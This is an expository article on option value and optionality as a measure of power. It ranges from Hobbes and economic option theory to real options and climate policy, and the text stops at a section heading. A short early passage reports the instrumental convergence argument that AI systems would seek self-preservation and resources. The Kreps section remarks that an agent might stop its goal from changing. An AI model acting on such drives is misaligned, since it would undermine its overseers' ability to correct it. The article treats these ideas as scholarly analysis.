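# Option value and optionality as a notion of power: keeping many futures reachable

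## What does it mean to treat power as keeping many futures reachable?

Power often means the ability to bring things about. Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists make this more precise by asking how much of the future an agent can still choose. An agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. On this view, an agent has more power the more outcomes it can still bring about. Optionality means having many courses of action still open, and option value is the extra value a position has because the agent can decide later instead of now. Money is the standard example, since a person with savings can travel, study or open a shop and need not choose yet. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a physically restrained person, who has little power because they can pursue hardly any goals.

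The idea is older than its formal versions. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. He called others, such as riches, reputation and friends, instrumental because people use them to acquire more. Hobbes tied power to a good that somebody wants and did not measure it by the number of futures a person could reach. But riches help with nearly any future good, and the modern accounts start from that observation.

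Economists approached the subject by studying flexibility. *The Mirage of Economic Efficiency* (EconoSpeak, 2008) recounts George Stigler's 1939 argument that a highly efficient business may lack the flexibility to meet changing conditions. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between menus when they will later pick one item from the menu they chose. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, thought economists had neglected flexibility, and pointed to people who hold liquid assets or delay irreversible investments.

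In a separate line of argument about artificial intelligence, Omohundro (2008) held in *The basic AI drives* that even machines with harmless goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that develops subgoals of getting more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis: a wide range of final goals share certain subgoals, among them self-preservation, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom explicitly used the word "power" much. Later authors used it as a name for the shared subgoals.

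### A fork with four endings

An agent stands at a fork in a path. The left path runs through a corridor to a single end state, L. The right path runs to a junction with three doors, which lead to end states A, B and C. Every end state is two steps from the fork. The agent can't go back, and once it reaches an end state, it stays there.

A state is a complete description of an agent's situation at a given moment. In this small world the agent's position is enough to describe its situation, so there are seven states: the fork, the corridor, the junction and the four endings. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left or opening a door. A state is reachable if some sequence of the agent's own actions leads to it from where the agent is now. All four endings are reachable from the fork, but only L is reachable from the corridor, and only A, B and C from the junction.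 The number of reachable states also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead one looks. One step from the fork, each path offers one new state, so the two sides look equally open, but at two steps the corridor leads to one ending and the junction to three.

So far we haven't given the agent a goal, which is whatever it is trying to bring about. A reward function expresses a goal by giving each state a number for how good it is by that goal's standard. On the fork, only the endings will have rewards, and each reward counts once, when the agent arrives. The attainable value of a position is the most reward an agent could get from there, for a given goal, if it acted as well as possible.

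A discount factor models impatience by multiplying reward by a number between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Since all four endings are equally far off, discounting shrinks their values by the same proportion and doesn't change the agent's choice. But suppose a shortcut puts L, worth 0.6, one step away, while the best room on the right, worth 1, is two steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent compares 0.54 for L with 0.81 for the room on the right, and turns right. With a factor of 0.5, it compares 0.30 with 0.25 and turns left, away from the more open side.

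### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that the right-hand path "keeps more futures open" can mean three things, which the fork example shows are different. It can mean that more states are reachable along that path, that an agent can attain more along it on average over many goals, or that its flexibility has value for an agent with one particular goal.

We can settle the claim about reachable states by counting, since three endings lie to the right and one to the left. We don't need to know what the agent wants. Empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions can shape its future states, doesn't depend on goals either. But a count treats all differences alike, so A, B and C would still count as three states if they were rooms identical except for their wallpaper.

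To average over goals, we need a set of goals and a weight for each. If every ending has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, the left path offers 1/2 on average. On the right, the agent can take the best of three rewards. The chance that all three fall below x is x³, so the average of the best is the integral of 1 − x³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. (For n endings, it is n/(n + 1).) Turner and colleagues build their measure POWER on averages of this kind. But the right path's advantage depends on the goals as much as on the number of endings. If no goal distinguishes the three rooms by their wallpaper, they always carry the same reward, and the right-hand average falls back to 1/2. If most of the weight is on goals that favour L, the left path has the higher average. Turner and colleagues accept this consequence in their own setting, where a dead end has maximal POWER if all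 the goals in the set reward it highly.

For one agent with one settled goal, the extra options may be worth nothing. If it wants only L, turning right puts L out of reach. If it wants only B, it should turn right, but a corridor leading only to B would serve it just as well, because it has no use for A or C.

The doors are valuable to such an agent because it may learn something before it chooses among them. Suppose it wants a prize worth 1 that is equally likely to be behind any of the three doors, while L holds a sure 0.6. If a sign at the junction marks the winning door, turning right is worth 1. Without the sign, turning right is worth only 1/3, so the agent should go left. The map and the goal are the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes from the information. Jones and Ostroy relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. Kreps gets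 a similar effect from uncertainty about future tastes. A person who is unsure what she will want may strictly prefer a menu of A and B to either item alone, while a person who already knows gains nothing from the menu over the better of the two.

An example in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* shows the risk of reading too much into averages. An agent with randomly selected desires can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's offer. It will probably wait, because today's prize has to beat the best of all the later ones. In a second version, the agent can play safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Gallow finds that an agent that chooses a whole plan at the outset is, all else equal, much more likely to pull the trigger than to play safe, because most of the available plans begin with pulling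 the trigger. A bias towards having more choices later is therefore not a bias towards staying alive, and few people would call that bias a pursuit of power.

### The best of a larger set

All these claims depend on the same elementary principle, that adding options to a set never makes its best option worse. If a set T contains every option in a set S, then T contains the best option in S, so the best option in T is at least as good.

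"Larger" here means that T contains everything in S and more, not just that it has more members. The three rooms on the right do not include L, so the principle does not rank right against left. It does imply that standing at the fork is at least as good as having turned either way, because all four endings are still reachable from there. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival. With some idealisation, a living agent can always get what it would get by being dead by doing nothing, so its prospects if it survives include its prospects if it dies. The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have acted anyway.

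Tarsney concedes that most real choices fail the containment standard, because each action shuts off something that another would have left open. Preferring right to left at the fork requires an assumption about the agent's goals. If each of the four endings is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, for instance, right is the better choice three times in four.

Even a neutral assumption like this does not always produce a ranking. Suppose chance decides which of four endings happens, and the agent can pull one of two levers. The first lets it rule out any one ending, which leaves a 1/3 chance for each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one ending to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three endings at 1 and the fourth at 0, has an expected value of 1 if it rules out the bad ending and 5/6 if it raises the chance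 of a good one. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one ending at 1 and the rest at 0, has an expected value of 1/3 with the first lever and 1/2 with the second. Which lever confers more power therefore depends on what kind of goals the agent is likely to have. Tarsney uses a case of this form to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

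The two-line proof also assumes that the options in S keep their old scores when new ones join them, and that the agent then picks the best option by those scores. Together these assumptions amount to five conditions. Gaining the extra options must not take away anything the agent values, because a loss at the junction would lower the worth of every room behind it. The agent must be able to ignore the extra options. Its goals must stay the same, or at the junction it may pick a room it would have rejected at the fork. Considering the options must not be a burden; Gallow points out that it can be rational to want a curated list. Finally, the extra options must not provoke anyone else, but Gallow also notes that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition.

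With all five conditions in place, the principle can look trivial. Gallow remarks that cost-free abilities are never a disadvantage, simply because of what "cost-free" means, and that this is as true of cost-free birthday candles as it is of power. Being better off with something also does not mean having reason to pursue it. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but most people sensibly do not try to make that much.

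Tarsney replies that the principle does affect behaviour, because an agent that expects to gain from a wider set of options will accept some risk to get it. In the fork example, suppose the agent will learn the rewards only when it reaches the junction, and expects them to be uniform random draws as before. It expects a reward of 1/2 with two doors bricked up and 3/4 with all three open. It would therefore accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending with nothing to have the bricks removed, since two thirds of 3/4 is 1/2. This answers the charge that the principle is empty, but not the point about the billion dollars, because how far an agent will go to get more options depends on its goals and on what it would have to give up.

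### Power to and power over

The fork example concerns only power to, the ability to bring things about. *The Grammar of Social Power* traces this conception of power, as a relation between agents and outcomes, to Hobbes and describes it as one of two great rivals in modern social and political thought. Power over is the ability to determine what other agents do or can do. A warden at the junction with the keys to all three doors would have this kind of power. The warden may have nowhere to go, and so few reachable states, but can still decide whether the traveller can reach three endings or none.

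One agent's power to do things need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so deferential that if any one of them proposed something else, the others would go along. Each can bring about any pizza on the menu, so they all have absolute power in this sense at the same time. Once two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, each can get the pizza they prefer only if the other lacks the power to prevent it.

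## When is it worth paying to keep a choice open?

A hospital can be valuable to people who never become its patients. Most of them are willing to pay something to know it is there, but the hospital can charge only the people it treats. If those fees don't cover its costs, it may close, and reopening it later could be very expensive or impossible. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that a subsidy can be justified in such cases, and had national parks and city transport in mind as well. Economists took up the idea and called it option value.

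Later economists defined option value as the most a person would pay to keep a choice open, minus the average benefit she expects from it. Suppose that without the local hospital a resident has a one-in-ten chance of having to spend 1,000 on treatment elsewhere. The hospital then saves her 100 on average. If she dislikes risk, she might pay 130 to keep it open, and the extra 30 is its option value to her. Option value can also be negative. A man who visits a park only in years when he has money to spare may refuse to pay his average benefit as a fixed annual fee, because the fee is hardest to afford in the years when he doesn't go. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded in 1971 that option value is never negative, but Schmalensee concluded in 1972 that it can be. Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, reconciled the two results, and Fisher (1997),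 in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reports general agreement that option value can be positive or negative.

This first kind of option value is similar to insurance, and it disappears for someone who doesn't mind risk. Another argument for keeping options open applies even to that person.

### A dam that can wait a year

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop but can't afterwards restore. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Analysts at the time usually compared the average values of uncertain benefits, and Fisher later admitted that he had done this too. Using only the averages ignores the chance that someone will learn the true benefits before having to decide.

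Suppose a government can build a dam now or next year. The dam is equally likely to be worth 100 more than it costs or 60 less, so building now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 on average. If the government had to build now or never, it should build. But a survey of the river will show by next year which value is correct, so a government that waits can build only if the dam is worth more than it costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45.

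A government that waited a year and then built without any new information would get 0.9 × 20 = 18. The survey raises this to 45, and the difference of 27 is the quasi-option value, the part of option value that comes from learning something before an irreversible decision. The delay lowers the project's value from 20 to 18, so the net gain from waiting is 27 − 2 = 25.

The figures 27 and 25 are the most a government should pay in two different situations. A government that has already missed this year's building season would pay up to 27 for the survey, because it would have only 18 without it. A government that can still build today, but will lose its permit unless it pays for an extension, should pay at most 25 for the extra year, because waiting means giving up a dam worth 20.

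Economists took some time to distinguish the two figures. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck applied ideas about financial options to business investment. They compared an investor's best result when free to wait with its best result when the choice is now or never. For the dam, that gives 45 − 20 = 25. Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same as Arrow and Fisher's. Mensink and Requate (2005) found a flaw in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. The dam example shows the same flaw. Fisher's formula subtracts 18, the value of waiting without news, but a government that expected no news would build today and get 20.

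Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a decision rule that uses the quasi-option value without this mistake. The government should build now only if the project's present value is greater than the sum of the 27 from learning and the 18 from being able to build later. Leaving out the second part can lead to the wrong decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so doing it now is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, so it is better to wait. Learning accounts for only 0.45 of that, so counting learning alone could wrongly suggest going ahead.

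Keeping the choice open is valuable because of the dam the government may build and the loss it may avoid, so none of these figures is an extra benefit that the river provides. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns against adding quasi-option value to a site's other benefits. If a government already plans to use the survey, the 45 it counts for waiting already includes that value.

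### What makes waiting worthwhile

The gain of 25 from waiting depends on the government being unsure whether the dam is good, learning more later and being unable to undo the dam once it's built. If the government already knew the dam was good, it would get 100 by building now and 90 by waiting, and if it knew the dam was bad, it would never build. If it were unsure but would learn nothing more later, waiting would be worth 18 and building now would be worth 20. And if it could undo a bad dam at no cost and recover its money, it could build now and keep the dam only if it turned out to be good. That would be worth 50, more than the 45 from waiting.

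Waiting can be better even when the step is partly reversible. Suppose the government can remove a bad dam and recover all but part of its money. Building now is then worth 50 minus half of the part it can't recover, so waiting is better whenever that part is more than 10. Waiting is worth less to a more impatient government. With a discount factor of d, it is worth 50d, so a government with a factor below 0.4 should build at once even though the survey is coming.

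The news must also be able to change the decision. If the dam were worth either 100 or 10, the government would build it whatever the survey found, and waiting would only reduce the average value from 55 to 49.5. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) finds the same in a more general model of natural resources, where the prospect of better information leads to more caution only if some possible news would justify using the resource and some would not.

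Graham-Tomasi also gives Jones and Ostroy's definition of flexibility, in which one position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, the positions an agent can reach from the first include all those it can reach from the second. By this standard, an untouched valley is more flexible than a flooded one if people can flood the first at will but can't drain the second. Graham-Tomasi shows that, without further assumptions, expecting better information isn't enough reason to choose the more flexible position. Flexibility makes the information more useful, but it may cost more than the information is worth.

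Sometimes the agent can learn only by acting. For example, people have to develop part of a wilderness to find out how much oil lies under it. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing about the river, but a trial dam costing 5 today would reveal everything by next year. The trial is worth 45 − 5 = 40, which is better than building the full dam now or leaving the river alone, even if the trial permanently scars the valley. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025) studies an investor who can commit to a project in instalments and learns more about it after each one. Such an investor may have good reason to give up a few options early to choose well among the rest.

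Economists have measured the value of keeping a choice open in only a few real cases. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008) about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the improvement now when they could wait a year and learn more. It came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement on average, though only 158 people took part and the payments were hypothetical. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found a smaller role for learning in their study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than the value placed on the forest's growing scarcity and its benefits to the rest of the world.

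### Not knowing what one will want

The government in the dam example knows what it wants and is unsure only about the river. People can also be unsure about their own future tastes. A diner choosing a restaurant in the morning may not know whether she will want steak or salad in the evening. Kreps asked what we can infer about this kind of doubt from her choice of menu.

In his model, we see only how she ranks menus, not what she later picks from them. Kreps assumed that she can compare any two menus and that her rankings are consistent, so if she likes menu A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. He then added two axioms. The first is that removing items never improves a menu. The second is that if adding an item to a menu leaves her no better off, adding it to a larger menu that includes everything on the first also leaves her no better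 off. For example, if she gains nothing when fish is added to a menu of steak and salad, she gains nothing when it is added to a menu of steak, salad and soup.

Kreps proved that when the number of possible items is finite, a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when we can describe it with a finite list of possible tastes. For each taste s and item z there is a number U(z, s), and the value of a menu M is

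V(M) = Σₛ max U(z, s), taking the maximum over the items z in M.

For each taste, we find the best item on the menu, and then add up the U values of these items. The person behaves as if she will discover her taste after choosing the menu and will then pick the item that suits it best. The U values can already include how likely each taste is.

Suppose the diner has two equally likely tastes. Under the first, steak is worth 10 to her, fish 6 and salad 4. Under the second, salad is worth 8, fish 6 and steak 2. Each dish on its own is worth 6 on average. A menu with both steak and salad is worth 9, because she will get 10 or 8 depending on her taste, so she would give up as much as 3 to have both dishes available. Fish adds nothing to that menu, since one of the other dishes is better under either taste, but it would raise the value of a menu with only steak from 6 to 8. So an option's value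 depends on which others she already has.

If the diner is certain of her taste, the sum has only one term, so a menu is worth as much as its best dish. Under the theorem, a single taste therefore cannot explain why a person would rank two menus combined strictly above either one alone.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that is unsure which goals it will have later. Kreps's formula closely resembles the average in the fork example, where we took the best ending for each goal before averaging, except that the weights now reflect the agent's uncertainty about its own goals rather than ours. A longer menu still adds no value if all the agent's possible goals favour the same option. The formula also assumes that the agent already cares about satisfying whatever goals it will have later. An agent that cares only about its present goal might prefer to stop that goal from changing.

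An agent that is sure of its goals gains nothing in this way, but it can still gain from waiting if it is unsure about the world, as the government is about the river. The mathematics is the same. If we treat "build" and "don't build" as the menu and the two possible rivers as the tastes, the best choices are worth 50 on average, or 45 after discounting.

Kreps's result describes patterns of choice, and the same pattern can have different causes. Someone who enjoys freedom for its own sake might rank menus the same way as someone who is unsure of her tastes. The result doesn't cover a person who avoids restaurants with tempting desserts, because she breaks the first axiom. Rankings of menus also can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. A taste that is half as likely but makes every dish matter twice as much contributes the same amount to the sum. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent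 preference for flexibility*, separates the two by letting the ranking depend on circumstances that an observer can see. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, do it by also looking at what people finally pick from their menus. Their method can reveal that someone failed to foresee a taste and so will pay too little to keep the relevant option.

### When waiting is also irreversible

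In the dam example, leaving the river alone keeps both choices open. But waiting can also eliminate choices, which is the main objection to treating option value as a general argument for delay. Climate policy is the standard example. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But much of the money spent on cutting them can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait until we know how serious the damage will be. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, worked out theoretical results on this conflict.

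We can reuse the numbers from the dam. Suppose that cutting emissions costs 60 and can't be undone. If the climate is sensitive, cutting now prevents damage worth 160, for a net gain of 100. If it isn't, the 60 is wasted. The two cases are equally likely, so acting now is worth 20, and waiting a year for better science would be worth 45 if the delay did no harm. Now suppose that in the sensitive case another year of emissions causes lasting damage of D, measured in today's money. Waiting is then worth 45 − D/2, which is better than acting now only if D is below 50.

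Neither choice here is more flexible by Jones and Ostroy's definition. Acting now rules out getting the 60 back, and waiting rules out the cleaner atmosphere, so neither set of reachable positions contains the other. The same problem arose at the fork, where each path closed off something the other left open. We have to compare expected values, because counting the options each choice leaves open can't settle which is better. Defenders of option value can reply that their theory includes what one will learn, and what one will no longer be able to do, in the value of each choice, and that this doesn't always favor waiting.

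This reply saves the method, but the answer still depends on facts about costs, damage and learning, and researchers disagree about which irreversibility matters more. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that sunk costs often have the larger effect, and re-examines that finding for cases where society can still avoid a tipping point, a threshold that triggers irreversible damage. Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, but conclude that society should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* adds the cost of later correcting a policy that began too weakly or too strongly.

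Large uncertainty can also favour early action because, as Pindyck points out, a small chance of catastrophe makes early cuts valuable as insurance if a society dislikes risk. This reason doesn't depend on learning anything, so it is closer to the resident's reason for supporting the hospital than to the government's reason for delaying the dam.

The value of waiting also depends on how fast we learn. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. Progress in reducing uncertainty has been uneven. Pindyck observes that uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide affects temperature grew between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although the panel's 2021 report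 narrowed the likely range. If no useful news arrived during the year in our example, waiting would be worth only 18 − D/2, and acting now would be better even if the delay caused no damage.

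## What carries over from financial option theory, and what does not?

A government that may build its dam now or next year is in much the same position as the owner of a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price (the exercise price) up to a set date. Suppose the owner may buy a share for K, and the share is worth S on the last day. If S is above K, she buys and gains S − K. Otherwise, she lets the option lapse and gets nothing. Her payoff is therefore max(S − K, 0). For the dam, S is what it turns out to be worth and K is what it costs to build.

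Because the payoff never falls below zero, the option's owner can gain from uncertainty. If the exercise price is 100 and the share will be worth 90 or 110 with equal probability, the option pays 0 or 10, which averages 5. If the share will instead be worth 60 or 140, the option pays 0 or 40, which averages 20. The share itself is worth 100 on average in both cases. The wider spread raises the option's payoff when the share does well, and it doesn't hurt the owner when the share does badly, because she doesn't buy.

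This works only if the possible prices lie on both sides of the exercise price, K. If K were 50, she would buy at any of these four prices, and her average gain would be 50 with either spread. For the same reason, news about the river had to be able to change the government's decision.

### Pricing an option by copying it

An option's average payoff doesn't determine its market price, because buyers and sellers may disagree about the probabilities and dislike risk to different degrees. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, and Robert Merton in a separate paper, avoided both problems by showing how to build a copy of an option from assets that already have prices.

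Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 60 or 140 in a year, and that loans carry no interest. A trader buys half a share for 50, using 20 of her own money and 30 borrowed. In a year the half share is worth 30 or 70, so after repaying the loan she has nothing or 40. An option to buy the share for 100 in a year pays exactly the same, so it should also cost 20. If it sold for 25, she could sell one, use 20 of the proceeds to make the same half-share purchase, and keep the other 5 without risk. The option's price stays at 20 whatever anyone believes about the chance of a rise, as long as the share still costs 100.

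Real share prices move all the time, so in the full theory the trader keeps adjusting her shares and her loan as the price changes. The option's price then depends on the share's current price, the exercise price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how widely its returns vary), but not on how fast the share will grow on average.

### When to invest

According to *Real Options Analysis*, Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977, when he applied financial option theory to projects that leave room for learning and flexibility, such as research in several stages. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs 800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for 100 now. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the factory is worth 1,100 today,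 so building it now gains 300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth 386 today.

Pindyck gets the same 386 with the traders' method, which combines the opportunity to build with a sale of 8.5 borrowed widgets so that the total value doesn't depend on the widget price. Building today uses up an option worth 386 as well as 800 in cash, so the full cost is 1,186, more than the factory is worth. If the factory cost less than 642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

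In this example all the uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a harder problem in which the project's value V keeps changing by random percentages, the firm can wait as long as it likes and it can never undo the investment. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book builds on models of this kind. If the cost I is fixed, the firm should invest when V first reaches a threshold V*, where

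V*/I = β/(β − 1)

and

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate on safe loans and σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value. The payout rate δ is a finished project's yearly income as a fraction of its value. A firm that waits misses this income, so δ measures the cost of waiting.

With r and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, σ² is 0.04 and the formula simplifies to β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With volatility at 40%, β is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7 times the cost. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest as soon as a project's net present value is positive, that is, when its expected receipts, discounted to today, exceed its cost. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of cost when r is 4%.

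| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) explains the rule as a choice between a larger gain and an earlier one. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 1 today. A firm that waits until the value first reaches V gains V − 1, but discounting over the unknown delay multiplies that gain by (1/V)^β on average. With β = 2, a firm that invests at 1.5 can expect 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22 in today's money. Investing at 2 gives 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and investing at 3 gives 2 × 0.11 = 0.22. Investing at 2 is best, which matches the formula.

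So the right to invest in a project with no net value today can still be worth 0.25 for each unit of the project's cost. At 40% volatility that right is worth 0.45, but the firm should wait until the project is worth much more before investing. Pindyck thinks this explains how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and uncertainty about future prices rose. The companies paid more than ever for land with oil under it, yet spent less on developing it and produced less.

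Greater uncertainty doesn't always make an option more valuable. McDonald and Siegel give two exceptions in a 1982 draft of their paper. The first is a project that tends to do badly when the whole economy does. Investors who dislike risk will demand a higher return as its volatility rises, and that can outweigh the benefit of greater uncertainty. The second is a project whose value could fall to a level from which it can't recover. If that level is close, wider swings may destroy the opportunity before it pays off.

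### What an agent's futures have in common with a call option

Much of this reasoning also applies outside financial markets. At the junction in the fork example, the agent takes the best of three rooms, so its payoff is one-sided, like that of a call. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, having three rooms to choose from raised the average reward from 1/2 to 3/4. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, it raises the average only from 0.5 to 0.55. The number of reachable states is the same in both cases, but having the choice adds five times as much to the average reward when the rooms differ more.

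An agent also has to exercise its options to profit from them. The rooms yield nothing until the agent walks through a door, and walking through one closes the other two. An option can be worth having even if it lapses unused, as with a fire extinguisher in a house that never burns. But if its owner would not use it under any circumstances, it has no value to her as an option. Waiting too long to exercise an option also reduces the expected payoff. In the example with β = 2, a firm that waits until the project is worth ten times its cost can expect only 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, about a third of what the best plan yields.

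Finally, most agents lose something by keeping their options open. The owner of a call on a share that pays no dividend loses nothing by waiting until the last day. Similarly, Pindyck points out that if δ were zero for a project, the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became. But a graduate who puts off training as a doctor loses a year of a doctor's income for every year of delay, and has fewer years left to earn it.

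### Where the analogy breaks down

The copying argument needs a traded asset whose price moves exactly in step with the project's value. Such an asset plausibly exists for an oil field, because oil is traded, but may not exist for a new product unlike any existing one. A firm can still compare its plans by their expected value, as the government did with the dam. But Pindyck notes that without a matching asset, theory can determine the right discount rate only with assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. Most of a person's options lack a matching asset. For example, no traded asset tracks how well a career in music would suit her, so market prices can't determine what keeping that career open is worth to her.

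Even where the formulas match, the same change can have opposite effects on a financial option and a firm's option to invest. In the standard theory, which holds the dividend rate fixed, a higher interest rate makes a call on a share more valuable because the owner pays the exercise price later, when it costs less in today's money. McDonald and Siegel hold the project's growth fixed instead, so a higher rate makes waiting more costly and the option less valuable. The risk of sudden ruin also has opposite effects. For a given share price, a share that might become worthless must grow faster in the meantime to attract buyers, which makes a call on it more valuable. A firm whose project might become worthless while it waits gets no such compensation, so its option is less valuable.

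The owner of a call option on a large company's shares can't improve the company, and she can look up the share price at any time. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that option theory fits a business project less well the further the project departs from these two conditions. They call the financial case "wait and see" and contrast it with "act and see", where a firm learns about a project by working on it and changes the project as it learns. Suppose a new material proves too brittle for aircraft. The firm could improve it, or try selling it to makers of sports equipment. One success would prove that the material works, but a failure would show only that one version failed in one market at one time.

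A project's flexibility comes from being able to abandon it. If the firm can always find another reason to continue, its losses aren't limited as the option's payoff assumes. A call option has a fixed expiry date and an exercise price known from the start, but most business projects have no such date, and the cost of the next stage may change as the firm learns more. The people involved also have different interests. Adner and Levinthal distinguish executives, who hold many options and can let one go, from the managers of a single project, who in effect are the option and may lose their careers with it. Managers at one technology company used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

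Firms can restore the analogy by fixing budgets, target markets and deadlines in advance, but they may then throw away unplanned discoveries. Adner and Levinthal therefore think the method suits overseas factories and technology licences better than open-ended research. Critics replied that firms can manage these difficulties. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggested that organisations invent rules of thumb that preserve the basic insight of option pricing. Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that discovering new possibilities differs from having access to a list of them drawn up beforehand.

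Their point applies to agents in general. A person who learns a language or moves to a city creates options that she couldn't have listed before, and she can often make her existing options more valuable by working at them. Creating and improving options is closer to power, understood as the ability to bring things about, than holding a call option is, since the holder of a call only waits to see what happens. Her options are also harder to value, because any list of them will be incomplete.

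### Options that rivals share

A firm waiting to open the only hotel a town can support may lose its chance to a rival at any moment, whereas the owner of a call option keeps it when somebody else buys the same share. In McDonald and Siegel's model, an outside risk of losing the opportunity has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the case where the threshold was twice the cost, adding a yearly risk of about 8% that the opportunity vanishes raises β from 2 to 3 and lowers the threshold to 1.5 times the cost. The right to invest in a project that is just worth its cost then falls in value from 0.25 to 0.15.

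Real rivals also respond to one another. Suppose two firms both plan to build the hotel when it is worth twice its cost. Each would do better to build slightly before the other and take the whole market, so the planned date keeps getting earlier. In models where firms compete to make the same kind of investment, this can remove nearly all the value of waiting, and firms invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs. Building early may also serve as a commitment that keeps others out. But when a latecomer can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, each firm hopes the other will go first, and both may wait too long. Adner and Levinthal warn that the results of such models are very sensitive to assumptions that firms can seldom check.

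Any measure of power based on reachable futures has a problem when people compete for the same option. Each of a hundred applicants may be able to get the same job if the other ninety-nine withdraw. If we assess each applicant separately, all hundred can reach that future, but only one will get the job.

### Why separate options don't add up

An investor who buys two calls can exercise both, so their values add. Suppose two unrelated shares are each equally likely to be worth 60 or 140, and she has a separate option to buy each for 100. Each option is worth 20 on average, so together they are worth 40. Merton proved in 1973 that separate options are worth at least as much as a single option on the bundle. In this example, an option to buy both shares together for 200 pays only when both rise, because if only one rises, the loss on the other cancels the gain. Both rise a quarter of the time,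 and the option then pays 80, so it is worth 20 on average.

An agent can usually follow only one path at a time. Its position is closer to having the right to buy either share but not both, which pays 40 unless both shares have fallen, and so is worth 30 on average. Adding the values of the two separate options would overstate the value of its position by a third. Lenos Trigeorgis found a similar pattern in the 1990s in projects with several built-in options, such as delaying, expanding and abandoning. An additional option generally adds less than it would be worth alone, because the options overlap or because using one removes another. For example, a firm that has abandoned a mine can't go on to expand it. Sometimes an additional option adds nothing, as with fish for the diner who already had steak and salad on her menu. How much is lost depends on the kinds of option and the order in which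 they come up.

### Do firms use the method?

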